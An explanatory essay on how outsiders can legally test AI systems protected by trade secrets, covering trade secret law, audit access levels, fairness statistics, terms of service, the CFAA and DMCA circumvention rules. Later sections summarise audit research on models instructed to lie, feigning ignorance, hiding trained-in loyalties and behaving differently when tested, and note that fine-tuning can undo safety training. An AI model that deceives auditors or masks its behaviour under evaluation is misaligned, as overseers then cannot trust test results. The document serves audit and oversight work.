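# Testing AI Systems Protected by Trade Secrets: Legal Routes to Access and Their Trade-offs

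## Trade secret law and the case for and against secrecy

A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not common knowledge and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Companies that build AI systems often treat the code, the training data or the trained model as trade secrets, and refuse to let outsiders examine them for that reason. The outsiders may be affected parties (people about whom the system made or shaped a decision), regulators, or third-party evaluators (who neither built the system nor work for the company that built or uses it). They want to know whether the system is accurate, fair and safe, and the legal problem is how they can find out without destroying the secret.

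A dispute in Houston, Texas, shows the conflict. The city's school district rated teachers with EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS that predicts each student's progress from earlier test results. Courthouse News reported that soon after adopting the system in 2012, the district announced a goal of firing 85 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. It also reported that SAS would not share its algorithms with the district or the teachers. According to Midpage's summary of the case, the district did not verify or audit the scores and conceded that teachers could not replicate them. A teacher with a low score could not find out whether a program error had lowered it.

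The teachers' union and seven teachers sued the Houston Independent School District. In *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District*, Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith (2017) weighed "the understandable secrecy surrounding proprietary algorithms" against the constitutional guarantee of due process and let the claim of unfair procedure go forward. He concluded that where a public agency bases employment decisions on secret algorithms, "the proper remedy is to overturn the policy" (quoted in Ravitch, 2017, *Audrey Amrein Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM*). According to the national teachers' union AFT, the case ended with an agreement not to terminate teachers based on scores they cannot independently test or challenge. That remedy binds the district but does not require the vendor to show anyone how the scores work.

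### What the law protects

The United States Code's *Sec. 1839* (2021), which the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 amended, contains the federal definition of a trade secret. It covers all forms of financial, business, scientific, technical, economic or engineering information, including formulas, methods, programs and codes. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The information must also have independent economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily work it out by proper means. Before 2016, the test was whether "the public" knew the information or could readily work it out. In practice, the people who could profit from it are mostly competitors, so the change helps testers who are not competitors.

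The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) sets a similar test. The information must not be generally known or readily accessible, at least in its precise configuration, to people who normally deal with that kind of information. It must have commercial value because it is secret, and the person who lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to protect it. The reference to configuration matters for AI because a developer can assemble a secret system from well-known parts. The preamble also counts likely harm to the holder's "business or financial interests" as a sign of commercial value. A holder could try to stretch that wording to cover embarrassing test results.

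Companies can claim trade secrets without registering them or having any office examine them. Graves and Katyal (2021), in *From Trade Secrecy to Seclusion*, point out that such claims are therefore self-defined until a court rules otherwise, often after years of expensive litigation. When a vendor tells a tester that something is a trade secret, it is making a claim that a court can reject. ALTO Litigation's *February Trade Secrets Litigation Brief* describes two examples from early 2026. A federal judge dismissed a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against OpenAI because the complaint did not adequately plead protectable secrets or their theft, though xAI could amend and refile. In a separate commercial dispute, the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, approved the reasoning that a company must identify the method underlying its software, not just describe what the software does.

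Even a valid trade secret is protected only against misappropriation, which means wrongfully acquiring, using or disclosing the secret. Under the American statute, improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy. The statute expressly excludes independent derivation and reverse engineering, which is working backward from a finished product to the method behind it. The European directive also permits independent discovery, and it lets people observe, study, disassemble or test a product that is publicly available or lawfully in their possession. However, it allows a contract to remove the freedom to reverse engineer, unless other law limits such contracts. The exemption for reverse engineering covers only what a person actually did, so a defendant who stole a secret gains nothing by showing that reverse engineering could have revealed it,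 as the Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 1136 Defenses* explains.

Both systems make exceptions for whistleblowers. The directive protects someone who reveals misconduct or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. The American act gives immunity to employees who pass documents in confidence to a lawyer to report a suspected violation, but Graves and Katyal found that courts apply it unevenly. One judge dismissed a claim against an employee who had given her lawyer about 22,000 documents. Other judges have made employees prove the immunity during the lawsuit, so they still have to defend themselves in court.

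A trade secret also does not give its owner a general right to withhold evidence from a court. The directive leaves in force any European or national rule that requires holders, for reasons of public interest, to disclose secrets to the public or to courts and authorities. Those who receive a secret this way may still have a duty to keep it confidential. In the United States, however, at least 21 states have written a trade secret privilege into their rules of evidence, according to *The Missing Algorithm*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*. The privilege lets an owner withhold even relevant evidence unless the other side makes a specific showing of need. Since 2015, courts have also applied it in criminal cases, and they have denied some defendants who failed to make that showing any access, even under a confidentiality order.

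### Which parts of an AI system may be secret

The claim to secrecy is much stronger for some layers of an AI system than for others, so "the algorithm" is too coarse a label for deciding questions about secrecy.

| Layer | What it is | Usual position |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | The product and release that produced a decision | Seldom secret |
| Input and output in one case | The data about one person and the resulting score | Seldom secret, though some vendors object |
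| Error rates | How often the system is wrong, overall and for each group | Usually not secret |
| Source code | The human-readable instructions of the program | Owners nearly always claim it |
| Weights | The numbers that a model learned in training | Owners of closed models claim them |
| Training data | The examples from which the model learned | Owners often claim it; privacy law may also restrict it |
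| Thresholds | The cut-offs that turn a score into an action | Owners often claim them, and fear gaming as well |
| Test and audit records | Detailed results of the developer's own checks | Owners often claim them |
| User manuals | Instructions for the people who operate the system | Owners sometimes claim them |

An unpublished error rate could meet the statutory definition of a trade secret if a competitor could profit from it. But it shows how well a system performs and very little about how it works. The law professors Cofone and Strandburg argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) that a company can disclose error rates, and the spread of outcomes across groups, without raising real concerns about trade secrets.

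Vendors do not always respect these limits. Graves and Katyal report that ShotSpotter, whose sensors detect gunfire in more than ninety jurisdictions, has claimed that even its data on where shots occurred are a trade secret, and that some cities have refused to release the data as a result. Makers of cellphone surveillance tools have required police to promise not to reveal that the tools exist.

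Less technical parts of a system, such as its manual, can matter as much as the code. *The Missing Algorithm* describes how New York police, looking for a beer thief, got no match from the store's camera image. An officer thought the thief looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so they ran a photograph of Harrelson through the facial recognition tool instead, then arrested a man it returned as a match. Inspecting the source code would not have revealed this problem, but the manual, which tells officers what they may enter into the system, might have. Police departments have refused requests for such manuals on trade secret grounds.

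### The owner's case

The fullest judicial defence of trade secrecy is *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.*, a 1974 decision of the US Supreme Court. Harshaw, a chemical company, had spent seventeen years and more than $1 million learning to grow a 17-inch crystal for detecting radiation. Former Harshaw employees joined a new company, Bicron, which grew one within about eight months of its founding. The Court held that federal patent law, which grants exclusive rights in exchange for publication, left states free to protect inventions that their owners kept secret.

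The Court was concerned with more than fairness to Harshaw. It argued that without legal protection, companies would spend more on guarding knowledge, limit it to a few highly paid insiders, and stop licensing it to manufacturers they could not legally bind to secrecy. Small companies, it said, would suffer most. On this view, trade secret law makes sharing possible. The same reasoning applies to testing, since an owner who can enforce a promise of confidentiality has less to fear from giving an evaluator access.

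AI companies have weak alternatives to secrecy. The Supreme Court made software harder to patent in *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank International* (2014), and *The Missing Algorithm* describes the decision as a push toward trade secrets. In Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* (October 2026), attorneys say companies now turn to trade secret suits partly because AI has relatively little other intellectual property protection. But according to the European directive's preamble, once a trade secret is publicly disclosed, its holder can never return to the position it had before. The danger is acute for model weights, because anyone who copies the file can run the model without paying for the training.

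Trade secret owners have reason to fear theft. *Apple sues OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft* (Tilo, 2026) reports that Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that former Apple employees had stolen trade secrets for OpenAI's benefit. By August, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*, Apple said it had reason to believe at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, and it called the situation "misappropriation at the organizational level". Because these are allegations about people who left for a rival, they are weak evidence that testers steal secrets, though good evidence that the secrets are worth stealing. An owner can still argue that an expert who studies a model for a lawsuit may later consult for a competitor, and that a careless evaluator can leak a file as thoroughly as a dishonest one.

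Then there is gaming. If a tax authority published its rule for choosing whom to audit, cheats would stay just outside it. The worry is real, but Cofone and Strandburg show that it needs four conditions at once:

1. The system relies on imperfect stand-ins for what it is meant to measure.
2. The disclosure concerns traits that people can change.
3. Changing them costs less than the better decision is worth.
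4. The change improves the score without improving the person's true eligibility.

A résumé filter that counts keywords meets all four conditions, because applicants can add keywords with almost no effort and without learning anything. A rule based on age fails the second condition. A lending rule that rewards paying down debt fails the fourth, because a borrower who does so becomes a better risk. Fear of gaming by applicants gives an owner no reason to refuse an auditor who keeps the rule confidential.

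### The tester's case

Secrecy protects bad methods as well as good ones. From 2012, the Chicago police used a "Strategic Subject List" that scored people's risk of involvement in a shooting, as either victim or offender. The department refused to release the algorithm, citing proprietary concerns. After a long legal dispute, researchers obtained a set of scores, worked backward from them, and found that age affected the scores most. By then the list included 56 percent of Chicago's Black men under thirty, according to *The Missing Algorithm*, and people on it were more likely to face arrest. The department dropped the tool in early 2020. In this case, secrecy delayed outside scrutiny but did not prevent it, and the police kept using the scores in the meantime.

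The second argument is that testers are not competitors. Trade secret cases have traditionally set a company against a departing employee or a former business partner, and Graves and Katyal read the statutes as reflecting that setting. They argue that companies now use the doctrine for "seclusion", meaning open-ended concealment from journalists, defendants and the public. One of their examples is Diebold, a maker of voting machines. In 2005 North Carolina required such companies to place their source code in escrow with an agent approved by the state election board, and Diebold stopped serving the state's elections rather than comply. The episode fits their thesis because an escrow agent is not a rival manufacturer. It also shows that a disclosure rule can drive away a supplier. Their collection of cases cannot show how common the practice is, but the legal point does not depend on frequency.

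Older law also supports testers. Kapczynski (2022) recovers largely forgotten Supreme Court decisions from the laissez-faire era that rejected trade secret claims when they conflicted with the public's right to know. *Kewanee* concerned a rival that former employees had joined, so the justices did not need to consider someone who wanted to check whether a product worked.

Cofone and Strandburg challenge a weaker part of the owner's case. The *Kewanee* majority thought trade secrecy tolerable beside patents partly because it gives weaker protection. The Court wrote that a patent is a barrier, while trade secret law "functions relatively as a sieve", since competitors can reverse engineer a product or invent it independently. Both are much harder with a system that scores people. Nobody can buy one and take it apart, its outputs are spread among thousands of affected parties, and the data needed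 to build a rival version may belong to a single company. The protection therefore lasts much longer than the owner's investment would justify. Justice Douglas objected in dissent that the injunction against Bicron's people could last forever, whereas a patent would have expired after 17 years, and his objection applies well to these systems. The innovation argument is weaker still when a government commissions a custom system, because the contract price already pays for the development.

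The owner still has a claim to keep weights or code from rivals, but it does not follow that nobody may examine them. Courts have sometimes accepted that inference, or something close to it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the use of a proprietary risk score at sentencing. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler has argued that the trade secret privilege overprotects owners in criminal cases.

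### Disclosure by degrees

Most of the practical disagreement shrinks when disclosure can be partial. Cofone and Strandburg propose varying it with the audience, the type of information and the context, as part of a wider test for when companies must disclose. An affected party may need only the reasons for one decision and the data behind it, while the public needs error rates. An expert might need the code itself, on a machine that the owner controls. Timing also matters, because a threshold that the company has already replaced is of little use to anyone who wants to game the current one. A court can also restrict how a secret is used, by letting named people read it for a single lawsuit and punishing any other use. The European directive's rules for trade secret litigation allow a restricted circle of this kind, provided that it includes at least one person from each side and the lawyers.

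A tester starts by working out how much access the question requires. Comparing outcomes between groups, for example, requires far less access than searching for hidden behaviour in a model. The tester then tests the system from outside, which needs no cooperation from the owner, and next uses the information that companies must publish anyway. If that is not enough, the tester can negotiate access with the developer, or rely on a regulator, a judge or an approved researcher with the power to inspect. A party to a lawsuit can ask the court to order access, usually under a protective order that limits who sees the material and what they may do with it. The last source is the records that the law required the company to keep, which may show how the system behaved on the day of the decision even if the company has since changed it.

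## How much access a test needs

A tester's first job is to state the question precisely. "Is this hiring tool fair?" is too vague to determine what access the test needs. Answering "Does the tool select women less often than men?" requires the tool's decisions and each applicant's sex, and the source code would add almost nothing.

A narrow request is harder to refuse, especially if it covers only outputs and error rates, where the claim to secrecy is weakest. But a tester who asks for too little access can miss a fault and end up worse off than before, because the owner can cite the clean result. Testers can guard against this by considering in advance whether the evidence would look different if the fault existed. If it would not, the test needs more access.

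### What each level can reveal

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access, where the tester can only send inputs and see outputs, from white-box access, where the tester can also inspect the model's internals. Grey-box access falls between them and might include a model's probabilities but not its weights. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access to material around the model, such as training data, code, documents and the company's own test results. A tester has to ask for that material separately, because even full access to the weights does not include it.

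| Level | Faults it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Wrong answers, unequal outcomes between groups, harmful replies | Rare failures that no test input happens to trigger |
| Scores or probabilities | Misplaced confidence, groups bunched near a cut-off | Why the score came out as it did |
| Activations (the numbers a network computes while processing one input) | Signs of a lie, or of information that the output does not show | Kinds of fault for which the tester has no examples |
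| Weights | Weaknesses to specially built inputs, abilities that training suppressed but did not remove | Where in development a fault began |
| Training data | Unrepresentative samples, illegal content, tampering, test questions that leaked into training | What the model learned from the data |
| Source code | Programming errors, undisclosed rules and filters | Anything a model learned that no programmer wrote |
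| Documents | Known faults, shortcuts, attempted fixes | Whatever nobody wrote down |
| Logs | What the system did in a particular case | How it would behave in other cases |

How much a reviewer can learn from source code depends on the kind of system. When people wrote the rules, as in much forensic software, the code sets out the method, and a reviewer can find mistakes by reading it. A trained model's code mostly describes how training ran, while what the model learned is in its weights.

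A tester who has the weights can calculate which small change to an input would push the model hardest toward failure, while a black-box tester has to search by trial and error. The tester can also fine-tune the model, or train it a little further. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. Fine-tuning can therefore show whether a developer removed a dangerous ability or only hid it, which matters most if the weights might leak or if customers can fine-tune the model themselves.

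Training data and documents help a tester decide where to look. Audits of widely used datasets have found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that earlier checks had overlooked. If a document shows that the people who rated a system's answers all came from one narrow group, the tester knows which biases to check for. The company's own test results save the tester from repeating tests the company has already run.

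### A fairness test from outputs alone

Suppose a hiring tool selects 60 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women. The women's selection rate is 0.80 of the men's (0.48 / 0.60), exactly the threshold of the four-fifths rule in the US Code of Federal Regulations (2024). Federal enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, but not one above it, as evidence of adverse impact. If the tool had selected one fewer woman, the ratio would have been 0.78.

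A result that turns on one applicant is fragile. Under the same regulation, even a larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers and lacks statistical significance. To measure the uncertainty, the tester computes a 95 percent interval for the difference between the two rates, using a method whose intervals contain the true difference in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. The standard error of the difference is

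√(0.60 × 0.40 / 100 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 100) ≈ 0.070

and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed 12 points. With 1,000 people in each group and the same two rates, the standard error falls to 0.022.

| | 100 people per group | 1,000 people per group |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in selection rates | 12 points | 12 points |
| 95% interval of the difference | −1.7 to 25.7 points | 7.7 to 16.3 points |
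| Ratio of selection rates | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 95% interval of the ratio (computed on a log scale) | 0.62 to 1.04 | 0.74 to 0.87 |

The larger sample rules out a difference of zero by a wide margin, but the smaller one does not rule it out. Even with 1,000 people per group, a tester can establish that a gap exists but not whether the true ratio is above or below four-fifths. A tester would need about 270 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of 12 points.

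The legal threshold may not last. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission is close to rescinding decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid inadvertent discrimination in hiring. That description fits the guidelines that contain this threshold. The same statistics would apply under any other threshold.

A tester can do this calculation without seeing inside the tool, but must know each person's group, which the company may never have recorded. The tester also needs all the decisions or a random sample of them, because an owner who chooses the records can control the result. To find out why the tool selects fewer women, the tester will need more than the two rates.

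### Trading access against data and computing power

In the hiring example, ten times as many records did what no amount of source code could have done. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, published in November, studied this kind of trade by experiment. They varied three resources together:

- **Access** was how far into the model the auditor could look, starting at the output and working back toward the input.
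- **Data** was the number of queries or transcripts.
- **Compute** was the size of the auditor's "probe", a small neural network that they trained to carry out the audit.

They ran every combination 64 times and scored the probes on cases held back from training. Comparing the combinations that score equally well shows how one kind of access trades off against another, such as how many extra queries would make up for a layer the owner refuses to show.

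| | Fairness gap | Swapped responses | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How far apart are the average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer return the model's response to a different input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B |
| Access | Prediction, raw score, then three hidden layers | Prediction, raw score, then three hidden layers | Reply text, word probabilities, then hidden layers at six depths |
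| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Probe size | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |

For measuring fairness gaps, more queries helped far more than access to the classifier's internals. Among probes with at least 10,000 parameters, going from 4 queries to 100 cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Using larger probes cut it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries, and access to the internals cut it by only 1 to 3. This makes sense because a fairness gap is the difference between two averages of the classifier's outputs, so it can be calculated from outputs alone.

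The other two tasks are scored by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC is not the share of correct verdicts. If lies are rare, a probe with a high AUROC can still flag mostly honest replies, because the number of honest replies it flags depends on where the auditor sets the cut-off.

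The swapped-response task models a dishonest developer who answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a similar input that had the opposite prediction and about the same confidence. Detection from predictions alone stayed at chance (an AUROC of about 0.50) no matter how many queries or parameters the auditor had, since a "yes" or "no" could belong to any input. On average, the raw score added 0.08 to the AUROC and the last hidden layer 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first added another 0.05, probably because it is closest to the input and keeps traces that later layers lose. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data made little difference.

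The access needed to detect cheating also depends on how carefully the cheating is done. When the researchers swapped in the nearest input that had the opposite prediction, without matching confidence, the raw score alone was enough to detect the swap almost perfectly.

For the lie task, the researchers used an existing collection of transcripts. In each, a hidden instruction told the language model either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and a user asked whether a simple statement was true. When Llama was told to deceive and asked whether Bishkek is a city, it replied that Bishkek was a type of traditional Kyrgyz cuisine. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction.

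The probes averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. They averaged 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and the hidden layer nearest the output, and 0.98 with that layer and all 3,000 transcripts. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less on average, so an auditor who can get the layer nearest the output usually has little reason to seek access to the rest. On Mistral, however, 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers (0.88) beat 100 with one (0.85), so an access rule based on one model may be wrong for another.

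Those scores apply to the kind of lie on which the probes were trained. Goyal and colleagues also tested the probes on three other kinds. In the first, the model pretended not to know an answer when the user stated a harmful purpose. In the second, it gave such a user a different multiple-choice answer from its usual one. In the third, it described its character as the opposite of what it normally claims. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on these lies. On the multiple-choice lies, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. When the probes used hidden layers, training on more transcripts made the results for the three other kinds slightly worse on average. The probes may have partly learned to spot the instruction to lie, which is absent when a model lies for another reason. White-box access is much less useful to auditors who have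 no examples of the fault they are testing for.

The classifier results need caution too. Each classifier took five inputs, had fewer than 900 parameters and was trained on randomly generated data, so it was far simpler than a real hiring or lending model. The researchers also knew the right answers, and they trained their fairness probes on 1,155 other classifiers whose gaps they had measured. A real auditor usually has only one model and doesn't know the right answers. The fairness finding probably still applies to real models, because it follows from how the gap is defined, but the exact contribution of each hidden layer to catching a swap probably doesn't. The scores are also lower bounds on what is possible, since a better method might get more from the same resources.

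### Where outputs are not enough

While lobbying the European Union over its AI Act in 2021, Google argued that there would "always be better methods" of verifying an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. Google's argument has some merit for fairness gaps, but Casper and colleagues are mostly concerned with the harder question of whether a model is free of some fault.

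One bad output proves that a fault exists. A thousand good ones do not prove that it doesn't, because the possible inputs are far too many to try and the tester has to guess which ones matter. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the answers to those questions and leave the underlying flaw alone. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a language model's tendency to pander to its users. An auditor worried that a model adapts its answers to a user's politics could collect any number of even-handed replies without settling the matter. If a classifier could not tell from the model's activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence. (It would not be conclusive, since a better classifier might succeed.)

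A rejected applicant may need only a tool's outputs to show that it discriminates, while a regulator asked to certify that a model has no dangerous hidden behaviour needs much more access.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because the outputs show how the system would behave in practice. The outputs show this only if the tester is querying the system the public uses and the system responds to tests as it does to ordinary use. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) points to growing evidence that capable models can recognise attempts to provoke them and suppress bad behaviour during the test. If a model does this, finding no failures is weak evidence that it is safe. The paper proposes training probes on the model's activations to find out whether it internally distinguishes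 tests from ordinary use, regardless of its outputs.

Experiments have produced conflicting evidence about how much white-box access helps in practice. Goyal and colleagues describe an earlier contest in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team limited to queries did not. A larger experiment suggests the opposite. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model with different tools and made ten guesses, succeeding if any guess was correct.

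The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0 percent with the best tool, which was black-box. A second AI model wrote many varied openings, and the target continued them as raw text, outside the usual chat format. White-box tools did worse than the best black-box ones. They helped somewhat with the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, but made almost no difference with models that had learned it from example conversations. Even the best black-box tools lost most of their advantage when those models had the strongest training against confession.

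These results weaken the practical case for white-box access more than the case in principle. Casper and colleagues describe what access makes possible, while Sheshadri and colleagues measured what one agent could do with the tools of early 2026. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that results on deliberately implanted behaviours may not carry over to ones that arise naturally. "Black-box" also covers a wide range of access. Raw text completion, for example, reveals no weights, but an ordinary chat window does not offer it, so a tester has to ask for it explicitly.

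### Putting the request together

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that access to the most capable models should be proportional to the audit's scope and the confidence it must provide. Its four levels of assurance range from the lowest, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, to the highest, where they can rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so even the broadest access request cannot currently give auditors that much certainty.

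A tester can examine a model's internals without taking a copy of it. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the tester runs analyses on the developer's servers and the weights stay there. The tester can then ask for the activations of one layer on 500 specified inputs, a request that is much easier to grant than one for the whole model. The owner may still object to releasing particular values, because some combinations of them would let the recipient reconstruct the weights.

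Query access also carries risks for the owner. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used ordinary query access to extract training data and to train rival models on the answers. This gives owners a reason to cap the number of queries, and a low cap can ruin a fairness test, just as a refusal to show internals would ruin a test for swapped responses. A request should therefore state how many queries the test needs, on which version of the system, and whether the tester may choose the inputs. Testers do not always get even basic query access. The outside investigators of the 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, could not query the main OpenAI model involved.

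## Testing from outside without the owner's permission

Anyone who can use a system can test it to some degree. A rejected applicant can apply again with one detail changed, and a researcher can do the same hundreds of times. Neither needs the owner's consent, so the owner cannot limit the questions or withhold the results. The owner can still close the tester's account or sue, and the tester's risk of losing in court depends partly on choices such as whether to log in under a false identity.

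### How an outside test works

The standard way to look for discrimination is a paired test. The tester invents two applicants and submits applications that match in everything except a signal of the trait under study, such as a name that suggests the applicant's race. Because the tester invents the applicants, the tester does not need to find out which group each real applicant belongs to.

Suppose a tester submits 400 pairs of applications to a hiring tool. In 340 pairs, both applications get the same result. In 40, only the applicant with a typically white name advances, and in 20, only the one with a typically Black name does. If names made no difference, each of the 60 split pairs would be equally likely to favor either applicant, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would occur a little over 1 percent of the time. The estimated gap in advancement rates is 5 percentage points ((40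 − 20) / 400).

Language models complicate this because the same input can produce different outputs. If the same application passes seven times in ten, one split pair means very little. The tester therefore repeats each query and periodically resubmits a fixed set of applications to check whether the owner has changed the system during the test.

Invented applicants are less useful when a system responds to a person's history, so testers can instead ask real users to donate their data. New York University's Ad Observatory asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political advertisements Facebook showed them. Because volunteers are not a random sample, donated data are better evidence that something happened than of how often it happens.

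In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five widely used models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 résumés from synthetic applicants for entry-level jobs, with gender and race assigned at random. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, and gave Black men lower scores. At a given cut-off, the differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points. With selection rates near 50 percent, a tester would need about 9,800 applicants per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2-point gap. The models are now old, and the researchers queried them directly, so the result does not show how any particular employer's hiring product behaves.

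### Terms of service

The owner's terms of service are the most likely obstacle for a tester. The law firm Steptoe, in *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models*, advises developers to ban reverse engineering, automated scraping and high-volume collection of outputs, and to make users click to accept the terms. A large paired test could easily breach the bans on scraping and high-volume collection, and using invented applicants may breach a rule against false information.

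Terms bind only people who agreed to them. Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025), a brief from a lawsuit discussed below, argues that Massachusetts courts do not enforce terms that a website posts without asking users to accept them, and that the owner must show harm from the breach. These are one side's arguments, and they would help an anonymous visitor more than someone who ticked a box to open an account.

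Scraping a website can breach its user agreement even if it does not violate computer-misuse law. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that the data company hiQ probably did not violate the federal computer-misuse statute by copying public LinkedIn profiles. Later that year, a trial judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and using fake profiles, and the case ended in a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.

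Bans on publishing results are harder to enforce than bans on testing. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids terms in standard-form contracts that stop individual customers from publishing product reviews or performance assessments. It makes an exception for trade secrets, so an owner could still object to a report that reproduced confidential code.

Closing a tester's account is cheaper for the owner than suing, and the owner doesn't need to prove anything first. Facebook disabled the accounts of the Ad Observatory's researchers in August 2021, saying their data collection broke its rules.

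### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. Owners can also sue under it. For years, researchers feared that breaking a website's terms would count as unauthorized access.

In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers who wanted to create fake profiles on hiring websites to test for discrimination asked a federal court whether doing so would violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The judge concluded that merely violating a public website's terms would not break the Act, and dismissed the case because the researchers no longer faced a threat of prosecution. Other courts do not have to follow that ruling, but the Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly a year later. *Van Buren v. United States* concerned a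 police sergeant who took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though he used it for a forbidden purpose.

A federal appeals court applied that test in October 2025 to two employees who had broken their employer's computer policies. According to *A 2025 AI and Trade Secret Law Retrospective* (Perko, 2025), the court found that "the gates were up", meaning that the women had access even though they broke the policies. A tester who breaks a rule about how to use an open chatbot is in a similar position.

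Some risk remains. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court left open whether only technical barriers count as gates, or whether contracts and policies can too. Using another person's password, or continuing after the owner has objected, is much riskier than typing unwelcome questions. Pathway's brief cites *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) for the rule that breaching terms is not enough for liability, but the court held Power liable because it carried on after Facebook had told it to stop and tried to block it.

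The Justice Department's 2022 charging policy also reduces testers' risk of prosecution. Under the policy, prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, and creating fictional accounts on hiring and housing websites is not enough on its own to justify charges. The policy does not prevent companies from suing.

### The copyright rule against circumvention

Section 1201 of the Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. An existing exemption covers research into security flaws, but it may not cover research into bias, because a model can give biased answers without having a security flaw.

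Researchers therefore asked for an exemption to study the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, including biased, sexually explicit or infringing outputs. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, supported allowing this research. The Register recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian followed her advice in October 2024. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the Register reasoned that the researchers' problems "arise from third-party control of online platforms" and that legislators or another agency might be better placed to solve them. An exemption from copyright law would not stop a company from closing a researcher's account.

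The refusal was less damaging than it sounds. The Register found, in a passage quoted in Pathway's brief, that section 1201 "does not inhibit" the proposed research where it relies on adversarial prompting (writing inputs meant to defeat a model's safeguards) or fine-tuning. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes a Copyright Office official saying of the research that "it simply is not within the scope of 1201". A tester can cite the Office's view, though courts can disagree with it.

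That view is less helpful to a tester who evades limits on automated use. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) describes a suit over a tool that allegedly used proxies and false browser identities to get past SearchGuard, a system that blocks automated searches. The court allowed the circumvention claims to proceed, including one against the AI company Perplexity, which had allegedly run the queries itself. It did not decide whether section 1201 applies only when circumvention is connected to copyright infringement. If it does, a tester who copies nothing protected has a good defence, but while the question is open, that defence is uncertain for anyone who disguises a script to avoid a query limit.

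The next round of exemptions has begun. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sets December 7, 2026 as the deadline for the first comments on ten classes of proposals. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

### Reverse engineering and improper means

Measuring a tool's outcomes carries little trade secret risk, but the risk grows when the tester tries to learn how the system works. Querying an AI system can resemble lawful reverse engineering, as when a tester asks a public chatbot questions, much like examining a product bought in a shop. It can also resemble misrepresentation, as when a tester logs in with somebody else's credentials.

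The number of queries can also matter. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), the defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million life insurance quotes from a website that gave quotes to anyone who asked. A federal appeals court held that the database could still be a trade secret and that scraping so much of it could be improper, even though each quote was public. Collecting enough outputs to measure an error rate is different from reconstructing the whole product, but the court did not say how many queries are too many.

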